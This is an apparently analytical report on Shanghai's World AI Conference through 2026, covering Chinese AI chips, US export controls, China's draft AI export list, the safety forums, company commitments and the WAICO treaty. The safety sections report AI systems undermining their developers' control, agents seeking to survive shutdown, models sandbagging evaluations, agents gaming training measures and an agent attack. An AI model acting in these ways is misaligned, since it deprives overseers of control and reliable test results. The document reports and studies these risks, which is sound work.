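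| System | Chips linked | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 900 A3 | 384 | Launched in March 2025, more than 1,000 in use by September 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as exhibited | 1,024 | Shown in July 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | Planned for the last quarter of 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | 4,096 | Announced in September 2026, chips planned from early 2027 |

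Huawei was already promoting the full-size Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, to European customers before the conference, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. In September 2026 the company said Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, but it probably wasn't selling the largest version yet. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reported that month that the Atlas 960 raised the maximum number of chips from 1,024 to 4,096, which makes little sense if customers could already get the full-size Atlas 950. A year earlier Xu had promised 15,488 chips for the Atlas 960, so Huawei seems to have scaled back its plans, or at least its first version.

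The older Atlas 900 is better evidence of what Huawei can deliver. Xu counted more than 300 installations in September 2025. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reported over 750 by the 2026 conference. Huawei also showed an air-cooled system for up to 96 chips that customers can install in existing server rooms. This is probably the more useful exhibit for many developing countries. They could also rent computing capacity from Huawei Cloud, which planned to open its Ascend 950 service to customers outside China on 30 November (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026).

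Other vendors also displayed larger systems than most customers need. Sugon promoted a cluster of 100,000 chips. Peng Li, the chief technology officer of the chipmaker MetaX, told Jiemian that China could broadly build clusters of around 10,000 chips, but that keeping the network stable at ten times that size was much harder. Peng thinks 64 chips per supernode are enough for many current models. Most supernodes in use in China have fewer than 100 chips.

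### Kimi K3

The most important product launch of the 2026 conference, Moonshot's Kimi K3, took place mostly outside the exhibition halls. DigiChina's editors thought its timing seemed coordinated with the event. Sacks found visitors at the company's stand competing for free use of the model, while in Washington the announcement had "sparked a firestorm".

According to the show notes of the Sinica podcast, K3 was the fourth Chinese model in a month to arguably reach the frontier. Four such models are harder to attribute to luck than one, and they suggest that Chinese developers were close behind the Americans almost four years after the main US chip controls began. The Trump administration was reportedly considering ways to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the US market, including an executive order and restrictions on the companies. These measures are poorly suited to the problem because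 anyone can copy a published model.

K3 is weaker evidence that China can manage without American chips. Triolo reports an allegation that Moonshot has used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. If Moonshot trained K3 on them, the model that best promoted Chinese AI in Shanghai was built partly with American hardware.

### Which chips do Chinese labs train on?

Chinese labs seem to train their largest models on Nvidia chips while gradually moving other work to Chinese chips. The evidence comes mostly from conversations and scattered reports, because labs don't usually publish a full account of their hardware.

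Practitioners told Graylin that frontier training still depends largely on Blackwell-class chips, which Chinese labs access through partners abroad. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. But Triolo notes that Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend. Training on Huawei's chips is therefore possible, though this one example doesn't show that it is the cheapest or easiest choice.

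Running a finished model on Chinese chips is much easier than training one on them. At the 2026 conference, Sixth Tone found companies working to make models trained mainly on Nvidia chips run better on Chinese ones. A "ready for DeepSeek" label on a Chinese machine is evidence that it can run the model, but not that DeepSeek could have trained the model on such machines.

DeepSeek's December 2026 announcement fits this pattern. The company said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Serving real users is a harder test of Huawei's chips than an exhibition, but the announcement concerns answering questions, not training. Triolo had predicted that Huawei chips would be used for answering questions first, and that the main training runs would move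 to Huawei only if the new system proved reliable or Nvidia chips became too hard to get.

Nvidia chips have since become harder to get. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before this, a Chinese lab could use Nvidia chips in another country without importing any. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

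### Do the US controls work?

Export controls clearly limit how much computing power China can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips in 2026, and Nvidia the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's because it makes about a quarter as many chips and each is much weaker.

The main bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign units before US controls on them began in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

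This also limits what Huawei can export. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 320,000 of the chips used in the full Atlas 950, enough for 39 full-size SuperPoDs if Huawei used them for nothing else. Chinese customers will want most of those chips. A foreign government can buy Chinese computing power, but China doesn't have enough to replace Nvidia as the world's supplier.

However, Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's doesn't measure China's share of the world's computing power, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips and Chinese labs have used Nvidia's. Epoch AI's numbers are also estimates of theoretical performance. They leave out software quality, which would make Huawei look worse, and the benefits of its larger systems, which would make it look better.

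According to Graylin, supporters of the controls say that weaker chips and extra engineering are what the US wanted, and that the policy buys time. Critics answer that Chinese companies have found other ways to get results, such as larger systems, more efficient methods and data centers abroad, and will keep what they have learned even if a future US government drops the controls. Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

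Triolo is more optimistic about the Chinese hardware industry. He thinks the full Atlas 950 could change the market once leading developers have tested it. He also expected those developers to have more Nvidia chips abroad and more Chinese chips at home, but the November rule makes the increase in Nvidia chips doubtful.

The new rule should also help settle whether the controls work. If the developers of models like K3 rented American chips, those models mostly show that the controls had a gap, rather than that they failed. Critics of the controls will have a much stronger case if Chinese labs lose the rented chips and still keep up. A slowdown like the one Moonshot expects would support the controls' defenders.

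Several people in Shanghai raised a different objection with Graylin, saying that labs short of computing power use less of it for safety tests. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient argument for companies that want more chips, and they might not use the extra chips for testing.

### How open is China's own offer?

Three months after Xi encouraged open source at the conference, China proposed export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, including 23 in AI that cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November, but companies immediately had to begin registering before they sold, licensed or otherwise transferred a listed technology abroad.

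DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft controls also cover chip design. The strictest category is a ban, and the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson gave the example of AI that creates and mutates malicious code. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would only be restricted. The spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that the list was not directed at any country. In July, Arcesati had wondered whether restrictions would come from worries about safety or about leaking know-how. The draft suggests both, because a ban on malware tools is meant to prevent misuse, while controls on chip design are more likely meant to protect an industry.

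The controls have broad exceptions for open models. They don't apply to technology that is already public, and developers who want to publish something new would get an automatic license. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In July, the heads of Chinese labs told Graylin they felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models, even as newspapers reported that new restrictions were coming. Graylin thought one explanation might be that the policy was narrower than the reports implied, and so far that looks right.

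But a license is still required, and the ministry could make approval less automatic later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers putting a restricted model on servers overseas, but not using one through an online service. A government that uses an online service depends on a Chinese company every day, much as it would depend on an American one. Running a model on its own servers gives it far more independence, and China wants to control that option for unpublished models.

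Similarly, the controls don't apply to products made with the listed technologies, so Huawei should be able to sell a SuperPoD abroad without exporting the knowledge to make one. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centers overseas would also get automatic licenses. These rules would help sales, but they fit poorly with the Shanghai Declaration's promise of platforms for technology transfer.

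The ministry also plans to take technologies off the list once they are outdated. Other countries could then get them freely, which is roughly how the US treats older chips.

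## What do the AI safety forums achieve?

The safety forums have made it normal for senior Chinese scientists to warn in public that people could lose control of AI, and they bring those scientists together with foreign colleagues every year. Their organizers have also produced a risk framework, a set of company commitments and a lot of test data. It is much less clear whether the forums have changed how Chinese companies build and release models. Several companies did become more careful in the autumn of 2026, but they had stronger reasons to do so than what they had heard at the forums.

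Safety is a fairly small part of the program. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, out of more than 100. No similar count for 2026 seems to exist. According to Sixth Tone, AI applications and computing power had the most forums that year, though safety was prominent throughout the conference.

### Who runs them?

| Event | Date | Host | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
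| Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum | 5 July 2024 | Concordia AI | Talks and recordings |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 22–25 July 2025, just before the conference | Safe AI Forum, with two Shanghai institutes | Shanghai Consensus |
| Development and Safety Plenary | 26 July 2025 | CnAISDA | Revised company commitments |
| Scientific Frontiers Plenary | 26 July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xuhui district and an academic alliance | Risk framework and other safety projects |
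| AI Safety and Governance Forum | July 2025 | Concordia AI | Talks and recordings |
| From Consensus to Action | 18 July 2026 | Tsinghua University and partners | Governance framework for agents |
| Closed-door evening dialogue | 18 July 2026 | CnAISDA, with Tsinghua and others | Nothing published beyond a summary |
| Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum | 19 July 2026 | Concordia AI | Five releases, including a new risk monitor |

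Concordia AI's forum is the easiest to follow from abroad. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened it in 2024 and cited both the Bletchley Declaration and China's Initiative. The city government evidently accepts a small organization discussing catastrophic risks at its trade fair.

The 2024 discussions were quite frank. In a panel that Concordia AI summarized, researchers from three Chinese institutions and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that existing alignment methods can't ensure that models are safe. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, suggested that developers devote 10% of their AI research and development to safety and security.

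None of the three main forums in 2024 was specifically about safety. That changed in 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) ran a three-hour plenary on development and safety. CnAISDA is a network of universities, research institutes and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for their governments. Its members launched it in Paris in February 2025.

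At the plenary, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation center at the National Development and Reform Commission, became the first official to confirm publicly that CnAISDA's founders had the government's support. This makes CnAISDA a more useful contact for foreign governments, though the support doesn't by itself give it authority. The Carnegie Endowment described CnAISDA in 2025 as a way for foreigners to work with China on safety and learn how China's approach is developing.

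Tsinghua's forums are broader. Its Institute for AI International Governance has held one at the conference four years in a row, and the keynote speaker in 2026 was Alexander De Croo, who runs the UN Development Programme. The institute's main release was a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries. The institute reported that at the same forum Zhu Xufeng, who heads Tsinghua's school of public policy, launched the Agent Safety Governance Framework, a guide to assessing what agents can do and classifying the threats they pose.

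Some of the most useful conversations probably take place in private. CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue on 18 July 2026 drew more than 70 people, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the US and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua named three kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) mentions discussion of shared standards and mutual recognition, but no agreement on either.

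In 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several groups at Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. It followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak more freely but also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the workshop achieved anything.

### Which Western researchers come?

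Geoffrey Hinton was the most prominent visitor in 2025, apparently on a first trip to China. Hinton argued in a keynote that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). The two are connected because an agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Hinton also appeared on stage at the science plenary with Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A photograph in the Shanghai government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) shows the two in conversation.

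Besides Shanghai's party secretary, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Hinton told Long that AI poses several kinds of safety risk and must stay under human control, and Long replied that China attaches great importance to both development and safety. The official summaries of these meetings don't specify which risks they discussed. Loss of control very likely came up, since Hinton talked about it so much in public, but a polite reception is weak evidence that the officials agreed with him.

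Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long worked on keeping AI under human control, also came in 2025 and spoke on a panel in the main forum.

Yoshua Bengio has been on the program every year since 2024, when he presented the interim findings of the international scientific report on AI safety that he chairs. It is unclear which years he attended in person. In 2025 he gave a keynote and signed the Shanghai Consensus, but the organizers of the dialogue that produced it don't name him among the prominent attendees, so he may have taken part remotely. In 2026 he called for mandatory safety verification, standard risk management and a fair distribution of the gains from AI, according to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference Committee.

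Concordia AI also lists Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office under President Biden, as a speaker at its 2026 forum, but doesn't make clear whether she attended in person. The forum's topics included open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

The Chinese speakers' remarks are probably more important than the visits. Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings everywhere, but a Chinese adviser who repeats them at home has some access to the people in charge. At the 2025 main forum, Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that systems that direct their own training could develop beyond what people can predict and control. Zheng had not previously spoken in public about such risks. At the safety plenary, Yu Xiaohui warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical,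 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that tests models and helps write standards.

The forums also lead to contacts elsewhere. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 and briefed technical staff. OpenAI has never had much of a presence at the conference, so the visit took some of the same discussion to people who don't come to Shanghai.

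### The Shanghai Consensus

The Shanghai Consensus came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began near Oxford in October 2023. The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, ending the day before the conference opened. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

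The signatories were mainly worried about deception. Earlier statements in the series had described the worst risks as largely in the future. In Shanghai the scientists wrote that some existing systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' efforts to control them. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they made three requests:

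- Governments should require developers to give evidence of safety, through evaluations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and monitoring before and after release.
- Countries should agree on red lines, actions that AI must never take, which others can verify. An international body should coordinate the standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards afterwards.

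樊, on the Chinese news portal NetEase, adds that the first request includes third-party assessments and a way to switch a model off at any time.

Thirty-two people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's AI governance institute. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, also signed, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu did. In that respect it was a step back from the Beijing dialogue's statement of March 2024, which the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had both signed. That statement proposed a ban on AI systems that can copy themselves, seek power or deceive their creators.

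The signatures don't commit any government or company. But two signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, have practical influence because they work at CAICT, which coordinates the Chinese companies' safety commitments. After the dialogue, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, though IDAIS doesn't name these people or report any promises they made.

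The next dialogue, in London in 2026, concentrated on misuse. The signatories predicted that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states, and they asked governments to recognize this as a common threat. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) says that cyberattacks should serve as a warning of later challenges, including loss of control. This change in emphasis may make cooperation easier, since every government worries about hackers, but it also moves attention away from the problem the Shanghai signatories thought most urgent.

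### The 45-degree law and the 18 models

Zhou Bowen first presented the "45-degree law" at the 2024 conference. On a graph with AI's capabilities on one axis and its safety on the other, balanced progress follows a 45-degree line. His colleague Wang Yingchun explained this as a ratio of about one to one. The "law" is a recommendation, and most of its supporters would presumably agree that the industry's progress on safety lags well behind its progress on capabilities.

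Nobody can measure the angle, because capability and safety have no common unit. A developer could reach 45 degrees by changing the scale of the graph. Zhang's proposal to spend 10% of research on safety is much less ambitious but easier to check. At the same forum, the law professor Ji Weidong supported spending one third.

Still, the idea has gained some official recognition. Huo cited it in 2025 as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. Xinhua Silk Road, a state-run information service, says the law is moving from concept to practical application, and points to the laboratory's work on mathematical methods for verifying software. That work is evidence that the laboratory does safety research, but not that any company keeps its spending or its releases in balance.

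The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is more useful. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it for developers of general-purpose models and released it in July 2025. They cover seven risks:

- attacks on computer systems
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI that does AI research without human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
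- collusion between AI systems

Each risk has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line that no model should be allowed to cross. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and the developer can release it with ordinary monitoring. If a model is between the two lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development, its release, or both.

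None of the 18 leading models in the accompanying tests crossed a red line, and all were in the green or yellow zones, depending on the risk. The tests give the "45-degree law" some of the definite thresholds it lacked, and outsiders can argue about particular results.

But a test can more easily prove that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. The testers may have asked the wrong question, or the model may have detected the test and underperformed. Results also age quickly, and those from July 2025 are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In February 2026 the researchers published a follow-up that included a harder self-replication test, in which agents had limited resources, and tried some countermeasures. The framework recommends suspending dangerous work, but neither the laboratory nor Concordia AI can make other companies do so.

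### What did the companies promise?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. CAICT and an industry alliance presented a revised version at the CnAISDA plenary in July 2025, and five more companies joined, for a total of 22. The new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecom equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models, so their joining extended the commitments to more products but did little for frontier safety.

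The first five commitments stayed the same. The signatories promise to have safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure and be open about their models. The sixth, which had been about advancing research on frontier safety, now also covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk situations. But the drafters removed the references to agents and robots and didn't define the frontier risks, which makes the commitment nearly impossible to break. Removing agents looks like a mistake in hindsight, because they were the main subject of the safety discussions in Shanghai a year later.

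Under the new seventh commitment, companies will take part in international dialogues and exchange good practices, and they could probably do most of this by sending representatives to the conference.

CAICT has at least asked companies about their practices, and by July 2025 it had collected 43 common ones and published short summaries. As Concordia AI noted, the summaries are generic and give little idea of how any single company behaves. They don't show, for example, whether Alibaba tests its models for help with biological weapons, or what happened the last time a model did badly.

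The companies' voluntary commitments, which don't define the risks they cover, also fall well short of the Shanghai Consensus. That statement, which scientists released the same week, calls on governments to make safety evidence compulsory and to set red lines that others can verify.

### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers, so it doesn't depend on what companies choose to disclose. It covers four fields: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The testers measure each model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, then combine the scores into a Risk Index, in which a higher score means more risk. A capable model with weak safeguards scores higher than an equally capable one that reliably refuses dangerous requests.

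The first edition found that the highest score so far had risen in all four fields over the previous year, by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. The scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in some fields, including cyberattacks.

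The platform's figures need careful reading because they track a running maximum, which cannot fall. A single reckless release can raise it even if every other developer improves. The comparison between developers is therefore more informative than the overall increase, and Chinese developers compare unfavorably. Concordia AI is a Beijing organization that depends on good relations with Chinese institutions, so its willingness to publish these results makes them more credible.

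In May 2026 the platform's quarterly report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, after launching version 2.0 in Shanghai, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise in the indices was far larger than in the first edition. It fits the rapid progress of AI agents in 2026, but some of it may come from new tests or a new scale, which new versions of a platform often introduce.

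The forum's five releases together fall far short of a complete system for managing AI safety, which is how the state broadcaster CCTV described them in a report relayed by Yicai's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). Measuring risks is only one part of managing them, and Concordia AI has no power over the developers it scores. But one of the forum's three themes was how to respond when AI agents get out of control, and a few years ago it would have been surprising for a state broadcaster to promote such a discussion.

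### Do Chinese labs take safety seriously?

Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin returned from Shanghai in 2026 with different views of what the safety forums achieve. In his section of the piece by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo argues that China is building a network of institutions that each do part of the job, so foreigners who kept asking for its equivalent of the British AI Security Institute were asking the wrong question.

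Triolo thinks the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be China's most capable evaluator because it trains large models itself. Its staff know how to work with a model's internal data and unfinished versions, and they understand how a benchmark becomes useless once its questions leak into the training data. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests for language and multimodal models. In Beijing, Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work more on defining which risks matter. Zeng's group has tested over twenty models and found widespread weaknesses, including in how the models behave as agents.

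Graylin found that developers treat safety as a matter of compliance, already see the government's rules as a burden, and pay little attention to weapons risks or loss of control. According to his contacts, regulators care most about content, such as keeping chatbots away from politically sensitive topics.

Triolo mostly describes evaluators, while Graylin mostly describes developers and regulators, so their accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Graylin accepts that loss of control is getting more attention in some safety institutions. Triolo admits that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that the laboratory's findings affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also builds models that compete with the ones it would be judging.

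China therefore has people who can find dangerous behavior in AI models, but they may have no way to stop the release of a model that shows it. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which developers can't take back if a later test finds such behavior, so testing before release is much more valuable for these models than for closed ones.

It is also unclear which part of the government would act on a bad result. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) leaves open whether the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission or some new body is responsible for AI safety.

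Graylin's account of the labs was probably right for July 2026, but it may already be getting out of date. In September Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In October it covered a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods for keeping agents from gaming the measures used to train them, and Moonshot's new limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks. The forums are supposed to bring about this kind of change in what companies do.

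The forums probably weren't the main cause. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and any developer of agents would have noticed. The Commerce Ministry had also proposed to ban exports of AI that creates malicious code less than two weeks before Concordia AI reported on Moonshot's limits, so Moonshot may simply have been complying early, as Graylin would expect. DeepSeek has a commercial reason too, because customers don't want an agent that cheats on its tasks. The forums may have helped less directly, since companies that suddenly need a risk framework or a test for agents can now find Chinese ones.

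Foreign organizations also use Chinese statements on safety in their own debates. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that worries about superintelligence, quotes Xi's "loss of control" remark as a sign that China is willing to coordinate. A public statement by a leader or a senior scientist can be useful in these debates even if no Chinese lab has acted on it.

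### What would show a change in practice?

The best evidence that the forums achieve something would be a Chinese company that delayed or withheld a model after a bad safety test and published the result. A staged release would be weaker evidence, and only if the company decided in advance which findings would stop the next stage. Otherwise it may just be a cautious way to launch a product.

Letting testers examine models before release would be nearly as convincing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua argues that scientists from several countries could decide which abilities to test and what evidence to require, and work out how to check a system without seeing its weights or trade secrets. Dong accepts that politics would still affect where people draw the red lines. If Alibaba or Moonshot let the Shanghai AI Laboratory test a model under such rules and publish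 a critical report, Triolo's network would have real influence. But the laboratory builds rival models, so the companies might prefer another tester that doesn't.

CAICT could make the company commitments more informative without any new law. It would need to publish what each company tested, which risks it looked for and what it changed afterwards, instead of the 43 general practices. It could also remove companies that don't report.

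Concordia AI's monitor offers an independent check. Safety against loss of control had stagnated by May 2026, so a lasting improvement in the Chinese models would suggest that developers were doing more than filtering content. The testers would have to keep some questions secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

Graylin heard another practical proposal at a session on cooperation over highly capable AI. Even countries that don't trust each other could agree on common categories for AI incidents, a reporting form and thresholds for urgency. The model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the US and Soviet navies reduced the risk of dangerous encounters. Several people in Shanghai also told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluations, perhaps connected to the UN. The first report of a serious incident from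 a Chinese developer to a foreign counterpart would be better evidence of progress than another joint statement.

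## What plans and institutions have come out of the conference?

The conference has produced one international organization, WAICO, and a series of nonbinding plans and statements. By November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members but hadn't started work. Its founding agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and only China has publicly ratified it. The 2026 Chair's Statement is the most interesting of the other texts because it addresses the leading AI companies directly and sets conditions for AI agents.

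### From a speech to a treaty

According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, the day Li Qiang spoke in Shanghai. The proposal had few details at that point. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

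Xi Jinping promoted the plan on 1 November 2025 at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Five of APEC's 20 other members are on the published list of signatories: Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Vietnam.

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters on 17 June 2026 that preparations for the global AI cooperation body were speeding up and that all parties were welcome (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's website links this faster pace to China and Zambia's promotion of AI capacity building at UN headquarters in New York. Zambia was one of the first 29 countries to sign.

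Governments sent different kinds of officials to the signing on 16 July. Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to the president, and Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brazil's minister for public management, Esther Dweck, also attended, according to a photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

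The next morning Xi told the conference, "Our vision from one year ago is now a reality," according to the text of the speech in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 world artificial intelligence conference*. Legally, the claim was a little early, because a government that signs a treaty of this kind usually only announces that it intends to join, and takes on the obligations when it ratifies.

Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam the next day. Only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. Diplomats posted in China signed for the other six, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

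On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision, which Xinhua published. Three days later the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to ratify and that the organization had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

### What did they sign?

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. These are the main rules:

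| Subject | Article | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aims | 2 | People-centered AI for everyone, more cooperation, a smaller gap in access, joint work on risks |
| Scope | 3 | Civilian AI only |
| Organs | 5 and 6 | A Council, which decides, and a Secretariat |
| Decisions | 7 | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| Quorum | 7 | Two-thirds of all members |
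| Money | 9 | Annual contributions, donations, income from projects |
| Joining | 10 | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| Entry into force | 15 | Three ratifications |
| Leaving | 17 | Written notice of at least a year |

Most of WAICO's functions are meant to help its members cooperate. It is supposed to run a platform that matches supply and demand, where a health ministry, for example, could find a supplier of diagnostic software. Many of the suppliers would probably be Chinese, because no other member has a comparable AI industry. Members are also supposed to train people, do research together, develop open-source software, and align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions that Magliveras lists involves licensing models, inspecting developers or investigating accidents.

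Magliveras suggests that WAICO could still produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. This seems doubtful, because WAICO's functions are to "align", "coordinate" and "share", and Magliveras cites no article that lets the Council impose AI rules on a member that disagrees.

Under the voting rule, if all 29 original signatories were members, 20 would make a quorum, and if all 20 voted, 14 could adopt a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just under two-thirds.) With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could adopt a decision if all 26 voted. Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for China, so other members could formally outvote it. But China, as host, will probably also be the main source of training and technology, so it would seldom need a veto.

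WAICO needs only three ratifications to start, which is a very low threshold, and Magliveras worries about what happens if it starts with only three members. Two members would then be a quorum. Decisions need two-thirds of the vote, so if both members voted, both would have to agree. Magliveras thinks a single vote could carry a decision, but that could happen only if the other member abstained and the rules ignored abstentions. Still, a "world" organization that two governments could run would be embarrassing, and China has a strong interest in getting more ratifications quickly.

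The annual contributions will follow the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Magliveras sees no obvious reason for this choice. It may be that nearly every country already has a postal class, which would save the members a long argument about money.

Companies and individuals may donate too, so a Chinese AI developer could help pay for the body that coordinates its customers' rules. The Council must approve donations, and they must not distort WAICO's purposes, but a new organization with many poor members may find them hard to refuse.

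### Is WAICO in force and working?

The organization was not operating in November 2026, and its treaty was almost certainly not in force. Guo described China's ratification as part of setting up the organization and promised to push for its actual operation, which would be odd if it had already opened. Two other governments could have ratified the treaty without publicity, but China would have had every reason to announce that it was in force. China may not have finished its own part either, since governments normally also deposit a formal document with the treaty's keeper, and Guo didn't mention one.

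In the months after the conference, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in his collection with colleagues that WAICO's first substantive work program was one of the things to watch over the next 90 days. In remarks in November, Guo mentioned capacity building and practical cooperation with the Global South, but no program.

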